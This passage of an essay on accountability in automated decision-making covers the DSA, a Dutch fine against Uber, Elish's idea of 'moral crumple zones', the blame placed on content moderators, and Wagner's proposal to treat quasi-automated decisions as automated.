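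When a platform wrongly removes a user's content, the user's contract is with the platform, which also bears the duties in the DSA. Data-protection fines also fall on the organisation. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) describes a Dutch fine against Uber, now under appeal, for automatically suspending drivers who had low ratings or whom its system had flagged for suspected fraud. The regulator could penalise the company for its process without finding an employee to blame.

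The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a broader kind of exposure in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure and so protect the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on pilots who had suddenly had to take over from the autopilot.

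Her idea fits reviewers better than Wagner's claim about legal liability, because blame can hurt people who never appear in court. For example, a moderator may remove the comment "Kill them all before they spread" because her screen hides the photograph of the wasps' nest. If the user appeals successfully, the platform restores the comment and may record an error against her. She could then lose a bonus, even though the hidden photograph made the mistake almost unavoidable.

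Few users know that a particular moderator exists, so they blame Facebook or TikTok. When the Oversight Board examined the Colombian cartoon, it also directed its criticism at Meta. A moderator therefore does little to protect the company's reputation, even if she faces some of the consequences within the company.

Protecting reviewers from personal liability also doesn't ensure that anyone corrects the software. When a Canadian judge sends an application back, the new officer may use the same spreadsheet and standard wording. Similarly, a faulty classifier can keep removing posts after a platform restores one. Wagner proposed treating quasi-automated decisions as automated partly for this reason. He expected that employers who could no longer use a reviewer to avoid the rules might give reviewers more time, training and authority, so that their decisions would count as human. That incentive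 works only if regulators examine how reviewers reach their decisions, and the Canadian courts have so far mostly declined to do this.
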